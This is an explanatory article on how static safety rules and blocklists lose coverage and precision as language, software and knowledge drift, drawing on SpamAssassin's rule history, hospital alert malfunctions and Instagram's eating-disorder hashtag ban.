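# How static safety rules and blocklists decay as language and usage drift

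## What it means for a safety rule to decay

A static rule is a condition that someone writes once and that software applies unchanged until someone edits it. Email providers use such rules against spam, social media companies against abuse, hospitals against prescribing errors, and AI developers against dangerous requests to chatbots. *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) points out that keyword rules run much faster than statistical classifiers, and that a person can easily see why a keyword rule went wrong and fix it by adding or removing a word. However, someone has to notice the error first. A rule decays when nobody edits it while words, products, software and medical knowledge change, so that it catches less of what its writers wanted to catch, or more of what they did not.

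*Writing and Testing New Rules*, the guide for rule writers for the open-source spam filter Apache SpamAssassin, begins with the "body" rule, which searches a message's text for a fixed pattern and adds a set score if it finds a match. Hospital rules have the same structure but work on patient records. One medical centre's alert suggests a blood test for patients who have taken the epilepsy drug carbamazepine for at least a year without having its level in their blood checked. The software identifies patients taking the drug by comparing their medication lists with a fixed set of drug codes.

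A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns whose appearance triggers blocking, hiding or review. For example, when the Chinese government arrested the artist Ai Weiwei, many Chinese social media sites began censoring posts that contained his name. The US standards agency NIST defines a blocklist as a documented list of specific elements that an organisation blocks by policy decision. NIST's older glossary entry for *blacklist* covers entities "previously determined" to be associated with malicious activity, which shows more clearly that the list contains only what its compilers knew when they wrote it. A lexicon is a word list that people compile to recognise a kind of content, whether or not anyone uses it for blocking. One example is Hatebase, an online repository of words associated with hate speech.

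Even a regularly updated rule is static between updates, and it can decay in that time. This applies to the blocklists of whole servers that moderators share on decentralised social networks such as Mastodon. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) found that most of these lists receive regular updates.

### Coverage and precision

Suppose that 1,000 harmful messages pass through a filter in some period. The blocklist catches 900 of them and also flags 100 harmless ones. A harmful message that the list lets through is a miss (in a hospital, a patient who needed an alert and did not get one). A harmless message that the list flags is a false alarm. Coverage, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of all harmful items that the rule catches:

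coverage = caught ÷ (caught + missed) = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful:

precision = caught ÷ (caught + false alarms) = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

A year later the filter again sees 1,000 harmful messages, but 400 of them use new spellings that are not on the list. The list still catches nine in ten of the other 600, or 540. One listed word has also gained a harmless use, and false alarms have risen to 260.

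| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 900 | 540 |
| Missed | 100 | 460 |
| False alarms | 100 | 260 |
| Coverage | 90% | 54% |
| Precision | 90% | 67.5% |

The new spellings reduce both the number of catches and precision. Alone, they would have lowered precision to about 84%, since the list would still have raised 100 false alarms but made only 540 catches instead of 900. The new harmless use affects only precision. Little of this is visible from the outside. The list flagged 1,000 messages in the first period and 800 in the second, a fall of a fifth, while the number of misses more than quadrupled.

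Precision also depends on how much harmful material there is. If the number of harmful messages halved and nothing else changed, the list would catch 450, still flag 100 harmless messages, and have a precision of about 82%. Coverage would stay at 90%. Such swings are common in practice. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004), describes one user's mailbox where spam ranged from 32% to 90% of a day's mail within one month. A fall in precision is therefore weaker evidence of decay than a fall in coverage, unless someone has checked that the mix of traffic stayed the same.

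How much the decay matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In email, a false alarm is usually far worse than a miss, because the user may lose an important message without knowing it. Fawcett uses a ratio of ten to one for illustration. If each false alarm counts as ten misses, the weighted total of errors in the example rises from 1,100 to 3,060. Where a miss is worse, as it may be with a hospital alert, counting each miss as ten false alarms raises the total from 1,100 to 4,860.

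### Five causes of decay

Drift is the change in language, behaviour, software or knowledge that causes decay. In research on data streams, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it formally as a change over time in the joint distribution p(X, y). For a filter, X is what it receives, such as the text of a message, and y is the correct label, harmful or harmless. Since p(X, y) = p(X) × p(y|X), drift can take two forms, which can occur together. In virtual drift, the inputs change, so p(X) changes. In real drift, the correct label for the same input changes, so p(y|X) changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives an example of virtual drift: a weather model trained on autumn data then receives winter data. Real drift would be a change in which illness a given set of symptoms indicates.

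In the 1,000-message example, the new spellings are largely virtual drift, because anyone reading those messages a year earlier would have called them harmful, but nobody was sending them. The listed word that gained a harmless use is real drift. The difference matters in practice because detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, so somebody maintaining a blocklist has to read messages and decide whether they are harmful.

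Asking what caused the change is more useful to the person who maintains the rule. Five causes account for the cases considered here.

Deliberate evasion is the best-known cause of decay. Early spam had predictable subject lines, and once filters began scanning message bodies, they could also look for words such as "viagra". Spammers then wrote "v.ia.g.ra", or put meaningless formatting code in the middle of words, where it disappears when the email program displays the message. Variants are altered spellings like these, or substitutes that keep a listed term's meaning. Censored users in China referred to Ai Weiwei as "AWW" or by the Chinese word for "love", which sounds like "ai", and Instagram users responded to the company's ban on eating-disorder hashtags by creating variants. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examines how players on the gaming platform still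 adapt their wording to get past a system that replaces unsafe text with hash signs. Evasion differs from the other causes because the rule itself provokes the drift. Fawcett expected spammers to find a way around any new filtering capability in time.

Language can drift away from a rule even when nobody is trying to evade it. During the Boston Marathon bombings, many people followed events on Twitter through the hashtag #BostonBombings, until users in Boston switched to #BostonStrong and people elsewhere to #PrayForBoston. King and colleagues observe that anyone who failed to notice the switch lost track of the conversation. Terms can also stop being useful because a topic ends. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards depicting "Iraq's Most Wanted", but soon afterwards few of the terms particular to that campaign helped much in recognising spam.

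In semantic shift, a word keeps its form but its meaning, or its power to offend, changes. McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022) give the example of "beta" in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*. Their sample of tweets from 2019 contained no offensive uses of the word, which mostly referred to test versions of software. Their 2020 sample contained eight, in which it meant a weak or submissive man. A 2019 lexicon without "beta" would miss those insults, but adding it would flag many software announcements. A word can also gain a positive meaning, as "sick" did when it became slang for "excellent" in the early 1980s.

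The fourth cause is a change in something the rule refers to, such as a code, a data field or a model. One hospital laboratory adopted a newer thyroid test and changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert recommended the test for patients who had not recently had it, but it still checked for "TSH", so it began firing for patients whose results were already in the record. Such a change can also make a rule miss cases. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the carbamazepine alert missed patients on a new brand, Equetro, because nobody had added the brand to the rule, and that an alert for the heart drug amiodarone failed in a similar way. A filter that developers wrote around the output format of one AI model would have the same problem when they replaced the model.

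Finally, new knowledge can make a rule wrong even when the words, codes and patients haven't changed. Many hospital systems warned doctors against giving cephalosporin antibiotics to patients with a penicillin allergy because the two groups of drugs share a chemical ring. More recent research points to a side chain as a major trigger of the allergy, and studies have found little risk of a cross-reaction. Three hospitals in Rochester, New York, removed the warning in July 2023. *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues, 2026) compared 118 patients from before the removal with 117 from after it, all with documented allergies of intermediate or higher risk. Cephalosporin use rose from 27% to 67%, and no patient had a recorded allergic reaction to the drugs.

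The hospitals updated their guidelines and trained staff at the same time, so the rise cannot be attributed to removing the alert alone. None of the 110 patients who received a cephalosporin in their first course of treatment had a reaction, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use*, a much larger study of about 4.4 million patients, supports the effect on prescribing. It included a comparison site that kept the warning, and found that cephalosporin use among patients with a penicillin allergy rose where the warning was removed. These alerts matter to the question of decay because each was working exactly as intended, and a technician checking codes and logic would have found nothing to repair.

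### Decay and rules that were poor from the start

A rule that performs badly today may have decayed, or it may have been wrong from the start. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), collected 68 faulty alerts from 14 sites in the United States. Thirty-seven had been wrong from the day they went live. In one, an analyst had typed the wrong minimum age (for example, 10 instead of 16) into a rule about chlamydia screening. The other 31 had worked at first and failed later. Most of the cases came from interviews and voluntary reports, so these figures do not give the true proportions. The later failures may also be harder to detect, as the team notes, so decay could well account for a larger share than 31 in 68.

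Word lists are often incomplete from the start. King and colleagues asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing the word "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the posts. Together they listed 149 different words, but the median participant listed only eight, and 66% of the words came from one person each. No two lists were the same. Participants would have recognised nearly all of the words as relevant if they had seen them, which suggests that the difficulty is recall. A blocklist that one moderator writes from memory will therefore probably have gaps before any drift occurs.

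False alarms can mislead in the same way. McGillivray and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier that relied partly on a list of offensive words. Two annotators agreed on the cause of 178 mistakes, and 96 of these were harmless tweets containing words that can offend in other contexts. A list that ignores context has this weakness from the first day, even if none of its words have changed meaning.

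The boundary between decay and poor design is not always sharp, because the same mistake can cause either. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an example of each. Several organisations had alerts suggesting beta-blockers for certain heart patients who were not already taking one. Their lists of beta-blockers did not specify how the patient takes the drug, so they included timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, and the alerts failed to fire for heart patients who used the drops. Another organisation had an alert suggesting treatment for smokers, and its list of smoking-cessation drugs had the same omission. This did no harm while varenicline, one of the drugs on the list, came only by mouth. In 2021 the US drug regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray entered the list automatically,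 and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used it. Measured by coverage, only the smoking alert decayed, because the beta-blocker alerts had missed patients from the start.

Decay and poor design are hardest to tell apart when the only early measurement comes from the data used to write the rule. Suppose a team reads a batch of harmful messages and lists every suspicious term in it. The list will do very well on that batch, because it includes terms that just happened to appear there as well as terms that are common in harmful messages generally. It will do less well on other messages from the same week, although no time has passed. Statisticians call the first result apparent performance. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect with records of 20,207 trauma patients. The researchers repeatedly built models to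 predict death in hospital, using samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, and scored each model on its own sample. The scale ran from 0.5, no better than a coin toss, to 1, which meant the model perfectly separated patients who died from those who survived. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815. With small samples, the apparent scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were on average much too high. With very large samples, the excess almost vanished.

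A blocklist might catch 90% of the messages it was compiled from, 70% of other harmful messages from the same week, and 54% of those that arrive a year later. Drift accounts for only the 16-point fall from 70% to 54%. The 20-point gap between the first two figures existed from the start, but someone who had only the first and last figures would attribute all 36 points to drift. Adding new spellings deals with the drift, while the 20-point gap calls for a broader list or a different kind of filter. To measure the two separately, the people who write the list need to keep a sample of messages from the original period that they did not use in writing it.

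## SpamAssassin: how long spam rules last and what it takes to renew them

SpamAssassin is unusually well suited to studying how spam rules decay. Its developers have published its rules, and many of their arguments about them, since the early 2000s, and anyone can still download an old release and run it on newer spam.

### How the scores add up

SpamAssassin adds up the scores of all the rules that a message matches and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, so a single rule seldom decides the outcome. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* gives the default threshold as 5.0 and calls it "quite aggressive", suitable for one person's mail but not necessarily for an internet provider's customers. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) quotes a rule that matches the misspellings "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra"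 and "Viaegra". A spammer who uses a different misspelling avoids that rule, but the message may still match others.

Because SpamAssassin adds up the scores of the rules a message matches, decay in one rule may have no visible effect. Suppose a spammer changes whatever triggered a 1.6-point rule. A message that scored 12 would stay well over the threshold, but one that matched rules worth 2.1, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.9 points would fall from 5.6 to 4.0 and reach the inbox. Irwin and Friedman found in *Spam Construction Trends* that the spam they examined matched nearly nine rules per message on average, so much of it could probably lose one match and still cross the threshold. The filter can therefore keep catching about as much spam while individual rules decay, then catch less once several have.

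### Two accounts of how fast a public rule fades

Two people who worked with SpamAssassin's rules disagreed widely about how long a rule lasts once spammers can read it. Loren Wilton's account, on the *Rules Project* planning pages of the Apache SpamAssassin wiki, was that people could discuss a rule on the mailing lists in some detail without harming it. But once somebody posted the rule itself to the user list, it lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, and was close to useless after a week. Sometimes a rule recovered a little a few months later, and in rare cases posting made no difference. Wilton found the usual effect of posting "moderately strange", since anyone could read the same rules in a downloaded copy of the software, and that did not seem to hurt them.

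Justin Mason, one of the filter's developers, plotted the history of a single rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, a post on jmason.ie. The rule, MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS, recognised a particular format for the marker that separates the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. A volunteer contributed it on 15 May 2004, it entered the public source code the next day, and it reached users in version 3.0.0 in mid-September. Mason counted its matches in every two-hour window from January 2004 to May 2005. The matches held about steady during the four months when the rule was public but unreleased, and declined a little more after the release. A year after publication, the rule still matched a good portion of spam.

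Mason offered two speculative explanations. Many spammers used pirated copies of their mailing software, so they could not get updates from its makers. SpamAssassin was also probably a minor target compared with the filters of the internet provider AOL, whose customers were worth more to spammers.

Only Mason's account comes with data. Wilton gave no list of posted rules, no dates and no counts of matches. At a constant rate, an 80% loss in 16 hours would halve a rule's effect about every seven hours, which anyone with a log of matches could have checked. However, Mason's single case does not refute Wilton, because Mason picked a very successful rule to show that some rules last. The rule also concerned the structure of the message, which many spammers could not change without a new version of their software, while a rule about wording is easier to get around. It became public through a bug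 report and the source code, not through a post to the user list.

Posted rules may also have faded so fast because people tend to write them when a spam campaign is filling their mailboxes. Many campaigns end soon afterwards whether or not anyone posts a rule, as the playing-card spam of April 2003 did. Rules that recovered months later could have done so because the spammers sent the same text again.

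Wilton gave his estimate during a debate over whether the project should keep its rules secret. Mason agreed that publication was a problem but thought an open-source project could do nothing about it. He would keep information secret if that helped convict a spammer, but he thought openness was worth more than a few months of better filtering at a few sites. Openness brings new people into the work and forces the makers of spam software to keep rewriting their product, which annoys their customers and leaves the users of pirated copies exposed. He preferred to publish new rules quickly enough to keep up as spammers adapted.

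Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* defends publishing spam rules with two cases. In the first, a rule matched the words "My Wife, Jody", which had appeared in spam since the 1990s. The rule kept catching spam after many years in the published set because many chain-letter scams depend on people copying a text word for word. In the second, AOL kept its filter secret. The filter recognised bulk mail by comparing fingerprints of messages, and spammers responded by adding random text so that no two copies had the same fingerprint. SpamAssassin's developers learned from a spam program's documentation that its makers had added this feature because of AOL, though the developers had assumed that open-source filters of the same type were the cause. Spammers had apparently worked out AOL's system by trial and error, so secrecy did not prevent evasion, but we can't tell from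 this case how long it delayed them. The developers also admit that technically skilled groups, such as phishing gangs, do follow the published rules.

### What happened to hundreds of rules

Larger studies followed hundreds of rules at once. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb ran SpamAssassin's tests on a large spam archive and tracked the share of messages each test matched each month. They classed a test as extinct if its share fell to zero or near zero during the study, as co-existing if its share held up, particularly towards the end, and as complex if its share fluctuated heavily or mixed the two patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 spam messages that reached a private mail server and about 3,000 school users in South Africa between July 2003 and August 2007.

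| | Pu and Webb (495 tests) | Irwin and Friedman (634 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Co-existing | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

The counts in the right-hand column add up to 624, ten short of the number of tests that Irwin and Friedman report.

About half of the tests went extinct in both studies, but the results are not directly comparable because Pu and Webb did not publish their exact sorting criteria and Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. For each test, Irwin and Friedman added up the month-to-month changes in its share, ignoring direction, and called the test complex if the sum reached 8.4. Every other test received points for each month: 10 if it matched between 10% and 80% of the spam, 5 if it matched less than that, 1 if it matched more, and minus 10 if it matched nothing. The final month had a weight of 1, the month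 before it 1/4, the month before that 1/9, and so on. A test with no matches in the final month received minus 1,000 points. They classed tests with a total above zero as co-existing and the rest as extinct.

Under these definitions, a test that went from matching 5% of all spam to matching one message a month would count as co-existing because it never reached zero. Pu and Webb would presumably have called it extinct. This difference may partly explain why the South African study found more than twice the share of co-existing tests. Under the same definitions, a test that never matched anything counts as extinct, although it had no effectiveness to lose.

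Pu and Webb also had more mail to work with, about 38,900 messages a month from a wide range of sources, against about 3,400 in the replication. Another filter had already removed the spam it recognised from some of the South African mail. The two teams used different versions of SpamAssassin, and only 383 of the 795 tests in the older version remained in the newer one. Irwin and Friedman consider a direct comparison severely limited. The studies still make it likely that many rules stop matching within a few years while a sizeable minority continue to match, but the percentages do not show why.

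An older and much smaller analysis, by Sullivan (2004), points to slower change. As Guerra and colleagues summarise it, Sullivan applied SpamAssassin's tests to 2,500 spam messages and reduced the results to two combined variables. The variable that stayed constant over time carried 70% of the information, and the one that changed carried 16%. Sullivan concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth. A filter could still lose a lot of coverage if its most useful rules depended on the variable that changed.

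### Six releases on twelve years of spam

Guerra and colleagues came closer to measuring how whole rule sets decay. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages that Bruce Guenter had collected since 1998 through bait addresses. They switched off all rules that relied on blacklists or other outside information, because past versions of that information were not always available. The table gives the number of rules in each release. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the previous release's rule set the developers had removed.

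| Release | Date | Rules | Added | Removed | Share of previous rules removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 | 53% |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 | 53% |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 | 26% |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 | 46% |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 | 40% |

More than half of the 2002 rules were gone nine months later. If each rule had the same chance of removal every month, half of the 2002 set would have disappeared in about eight months, while half of the 2007 set would have taken more than three years to disappear. But removal is only a rough sign of decay, because developers also have reason to drop rules that raise false alarms or duplicate other rules. The later rules may also have survived longer because the developers pruned less often.

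A more direct measure is how much spam each release still caught. For every message, Guerra and colleagues recorded which releases scored it at or above 5.0, the usual spam threshold. An algorithm then sorted messages with similar results into four groups. The bottom row of the next table is the average of the four groups, weighted by size.

| Group of messages | Share of archive | 2.4.3 (2002) | 2.6.4 (2003) | 3.0.0 (2004) | 3.1.0 (2005) | 3.2.0 (2007) | 3.3.0 (2009) |
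|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Spam that mainly the last two releases caught | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Spam that mainly the last release caught | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Spam that no release caught reliably | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All messages | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

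The second row is the clearest evidence of decay. This kind of spam became the most common around 2004 and was still almost half of the total in 2010, yet the 2004 release caught only 2% of it. That release did well against classical spam, which the researchers think is made up of messages that use words like "Viagra" undisguised, but classical spam was only about a fifth of the total by 2010. If the catch rates within each group stayed the same, a copy of version 3.0.0 that was never updated would have caught fewer than one in five spam messages in 2010. It would probably have done better with blacklists switched on.

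The fourth row shows a drawback of renewing the rules. Most of this spam dates from before 2002, and the researchers suspect that later releases dropped the rules against it because it had become rare. The 2007 release caught a third of it and the 2009 release caught none, just as it was becoming slightly more common again.

The researchers also identified the "best" release for each message, the one with the most matching rules. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest peaked on spam from the year before it came out. Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers notice when a new release detects their techniques and start to drop those techniques.

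### Did the spammers react?

The archive provides much stronger evidence for the decay than for this explanation. Developers write rules from spam they have already seen, so a new release would fit the previous year's spam best even if no spammer ever looked at the rules. This is the same problem of apparent performance that arises with statistical models.

The "best release" measure is also relative. Release 3.3.0 came out two years after 3.2.0, so its writers could study the spam of 2007 and 2008. It was the best release on spam from several years before it was published, except 2006. When 3.2.0 fell below 30% in 2007, it may have been catching as much spam as before, with 3.3.0 matching more rules on the same messages.

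The archive itself also changed between 2006 and 2007. Guenter explains in *SPAM Archive*, the collection's web page, that one of the traps was a wildcard address, which accepts mail for any name at a domain. During 2006 it received more and more spam, all of it duplicating spam from the other addresses, and Guenter switched it off. Wang, Irani and Pu analysed 5.1 million messages from the same collection in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* and attribute its 2006 spike to this trap. The spammers who sent most heavily to the wildcard address may therefore have dominated the 2006 mail and shrunk to a small share in 2007 without changing their methods. Rerunning both years without that address's mail would show how much of the fall remains.

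Guerra and colleagues also looked at individual techniques, such as disguising words with formatting code. Pu and Webb had observed that spammers often did this in 2003, but less and less from the end of that year. SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004, and Guerra and colleagues regard this as support for the idea that detection led spammers to abandon it. But the decline began months before the release, which their table dates to June and Mason dates to September. Spammers may have been responding to other filters or to SpamAssassin's public development code, or the trick may have been going out of use anyway.

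Most of the techniques they examined did become less common after a release detected them. Spam with subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of the total to 1% after release 2.4.3, and an invalid kind of message identifier fell from 23% to 1% after 2.6.4. But some techniques spread despite detection. Illegal characters in the subject line, for example, rose from 1% of spam to 5%. It is hard to know how many of the declines would have happened anyway, because there was no comparison group of techniques that no rule detected. Developers tend to write rules against techniques that are common at the time, and a technique at its peak is likely to decline.

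Spammers also change what they sell. Wang and colleagues found that business offers were the leading topic until 2004, after which the top spot changed more often among software, adult products, free products and others. A rule about software offers will match less spam when spammers switch to pills, even if no spammer knows the rule exists.

Finally, the archive contains no legitimate mail, so the study could not measure precision. A rule that matched every email would look excellent in such a study, and SpamAssassin's FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, which treated any date in 2010 or later as suspicious, eventually matched almost every new one. According to *SAY2K10 Doh* (jmason.ie, 2010), Lee Maguire noticed the flaw more than a year ahead. Mason corrected the rule in the development code but forgot to copy the correction to the stable version. On 1 January 2010 the rule began to match most new mail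 and added up to 3.6 points to each message, so a legitimate message could count as spam with as little as 1.4 more. The project issued a corrected rule at about 19:00 UTC that day, according to the official announcement (O'Shea, *NOTICE*, 2010). The rule's precision collapsed because the year changed, without anyone trying to evade it.

The same rule may have distorted the study. O'Shea lists versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 as affected, and the study's archive ran to February 2010. Guerra and colleagues found that 3.2.0 became the best release for a growing share of spam in 2010, and suggested that spammers might be returning to an old tactic. If they ran 3.2.0 in its original form, nearly every message dated 2010 matched this extra rule, which could explain at least part of the rise.

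### How the project renews its rules

Frequent renewal can keep up with these changes. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project, found that the filter's effectiveness stayed about the same over two years while both the spam and the filter changed. At that time, new rules reached users only with a new version of the software. In the section on releases in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, the filter's developers complained that rules lost their effectiveness too quickly for this and did not reach users while they worked best. They wrote sa-update, a program that downloads rules and scores separately from the software, and included it from version 3.1.0.

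Renewal begins with volunteers who sort their own mail into spam and legitimate messages. Apache SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* requires recipients to check every message by hand, because only they know which newsletters they signed up for. Reports from a provider's "report as spam" button don't qualify, because some people press it to unsubscribe. The project asks for a representative mix of mail, including spam that is easy to catch. It accepts legitimate mail up to six years old but spam only up to two months old, which suggests that the developers expect spam to go out of date much faster.

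Each night, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs*, the volunteers' computers download the latest development version of SpamAssassin and run it on this mail. The volunteers upload a log with one line per message, listing the rules it matched, but the messages stay on their computers. On Saturdays they run a slower check that includes rules relying on outside information, such as blacklists. A web tool, documented in Apache SpamAssassin's *The Rule-QA application*, combines the logs and shows each rule's match rate by message age in weeks, so a developer can see whether the rate is falling.

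New rules start in a developer's "sandbox", a test area. To enter the active set, a rule has to meet criteria that appear in the part of Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* on promotion. It should match more than 0.25% of spam and less than 1% of legitimate mail, and have an "S/O ratio" of at least 0.95. An example in the code of Apache SpamAssassin's promotion script shows how the ratio works. A test that matches 8.77% of spam and 0.21% of legitimate mail has a ratio of 0.977:

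S/O = spam match rate ÷ (spam match rate + legitimate match rate) = 8.77 ÷ (8.77 + 0.21) ≈ 0.977

This is the precision the rule would have if spam and legitimate mail arrived in equal numbers, so the mix of traffic does not affect it. For most rules it is also the strictest of the three criteria. A rule that matches 0.25% of spam can match at most about 0.013% of legitimate mail, and the separate 1% limit matters only for rules that match more than 19% of spam.

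The developer who proposed these numbers called them "ball-park figures", and they have not been applied consistently. In the feature request *RFE*, Mason (2006) quotes a minimum spam match rate of 0.02 from the program itself. Another copy of Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* has a warning that the promotion page is out of date.

The script publishes a rule only if it met the criteria in each of the last three nightly checks it uses. It makes an exception for new rules so that the project can respond quickly to a sudden outbreak. If fewer than three volunteers have sent results, it publishes no new list. A rule that stops performing drops out of the active set automatically. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle* calls this the "normal attrition process" for spam rules. But the script always publishes rules that depend on outside information, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule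 Promotion and the sa-update Backend*. The "core" rules, which come with the software, need not meet any criteria. If a core rule does badly for a long time, a developer has to delete it by hand.

After that, a program recalculates the scores. It has to score the rules together because the right score for one depends on which others match the same messages. The scores are set to catch as much spam as possible with few false alarms. The result goes out as a signed package, which sa-update downloads. The process was still running on 29 November 2025, the date of an automatic commit titled *updated scores for revision 1930041 active rules added since last mass-check* (Apache SpamAssassin, 2025). People still write many of the rules, though. Apache's change log (2025) shows a developer adding phishing rules on 26 August.

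Users benefit from new rules only if they run sa-update. In June 2025 somebody asked on a Debian mailing list (2025) whether SpamAssassin was unsafe in the stable edition of Debian because the rules in the package become obsolete. Debian is a version of Linux, and packages in its stable edition change very little between releases. The reply was that Debian fully supports sa-update. Without sa-update, the packaged rules stay fixed and will decay like those of release 3.0.0 in the study above.

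### When renewal fails

Legitimate mail has repeatedly been scarce because people are reluctant to share their own, even as logs, whereas bait addresses collect spam without any effort. In 2011 the program that calculates scores needed at least 150,000 legitimate messages. A contributor to the discussion that Chan (2010) opened in *Limit corpora network test age in score generation* calculated that the newest 150,000 went back 4.6 years, to April 2007. About 30% of the legitimate mail came from one person's collection and dated from 2008 or earlier.

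Such old mail misrepresents how rules perform now. When the project added that collection back in October 2011, the share of legitimate mail from senders on a list of trusted servers appeared to fall from about 62% to 47%, which made the list look less useful than it was. Old messages also cause problems for rules that check links against blacklists. Mason described a website where he had once offered software. He let the address expire, a Russian link farm took it over, and an innocent old message with that link now matched a blacklist rule. Another developer, Kevin McGrail, worried that under any age limit, spammers could return to their old tricks once the examples had expired. Release 3.3.0 missed spam that 3.2.0 had partly caught, which suggests that his concern was justified.

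Updates have also stopped for other reasons. Apache SpamAssassin's *No rule updates since 2011-11-02* reports a stoppage of at least two weeks, even though the project had calculated new scores in that time. Apache SpamAssassin's *For more than 15 days I've been getting "no fresh updates* is a user's 2023 complaint about a gap of similar length. An update can also do harm. In February 2014 a test rule for the most obvious spam was released by accident with the default score of 1.0. Staal (2014) explained to network operators who were seeing a flood of spam that the rule it partly replaced had given the same messages about 3 points, so those messages now scored about two points lower.

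In April 2026 the shortage of legitimate mail stopped the updates. The minimum was by then 100,000 messages, but the scoring program found only 66,682 and stopped. John Hardin, a developer who circulated an analysis of the failure on the mailing list, said a volunteer's scheduling problem had left the weekly check short of legitimate mail. That check includes rules that rely on outside information. The nightly program calculates one set of scores from the weekly check and another from the daily checks. On every day except Sunday it starts with the weekly data, and the script stops at the first error. As a result, it published nothing, even though there might have been enough mail to calculate scores from the daily data. The failure email did not mention that the program had never processed the daily data.

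One bad Saturday was enough to block updates for a week, because the program uses the results of the weekly check for seven days. Hardin expected the system to recover on its own after that. He proposed calculating the two sets independently and keeping the old scores for whichever set failed, so that new rules and corrections could still go out. This would not bring in more legitimate mail, and it would make a shortage of it easier to overlook, since updates would still appear with half of their scores unchanged. The proposal does include a note in the commit message whenever that happens.

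A stoppage does the most harm when a correction is waiting. On 6 April, a few days before the failure that Hardin described, SpamAssassin stopped working on some servers that run the administration software Plesk. On its support page, Plesk blamed a bug on SpamAssassin's side and said the developers had fixed it but not yet published the fix. Plesk did not explain the delay there, so it may be unrelated to the mail shortage. In the meantime, Plesk advised administrators to switch off sa-update.

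## Instagram's banned eating-disorder hashtags

The spam archive had no comparison group, so it could not show whether spammers changed their messages because of SpamAssassin's rules. Instagram's spring 2012 ban on eating-disorder hashtags offers a better test. The ban covered a short list of hashtags, its approximate date is known, and people used the same hashtags on Twitter, which had no such ban.

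The hashtags marked posts that promote eating disorders, often as a lifestyle rather than an illness. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, traces the ban to bad publicity. In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of such posts on the blogging site Tumblr. Other publications then criticised Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr for failing to act, and by May all three companies had announced measures.

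### What Instagram blocked

Instagram applied its blocklist only to searches. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, a search for a banned tag returned nothing. For other tags, users saw a warning about graphic content and links to sources of help before they could see the results. People could still use any of these tags on a post, and the post stayed up. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, therefore call a tag ban a softer form of moderation than deleting comments.

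Instagram's list of banned hashtags misses a post promoting eating disorders if people can still find the post by searching for its tags. Changing one letter of a banned tag created a new tag that the search would return.

Instagram never published a full list of the banned tags, and the date usually given for the ban, 1 April 2012, is an estimate by researchers. Gerrard reports that the banned terms later varied from day to day, so someone was editing the list at least some of the time. Studies from outside the company therefore measure what got past a list that was only partly static.

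### How researchers counted the variants

In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) carried out the first large study of the ban. They could not search for the banned tags, so they began with nine related tags that still worked. They collected posts with those tags for 30 days and picked out the 222 most popular hashtags related to eating disorders. They removed ambiguous tags and tags about recovery by hand, then used the remaining 72 to gather 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014.

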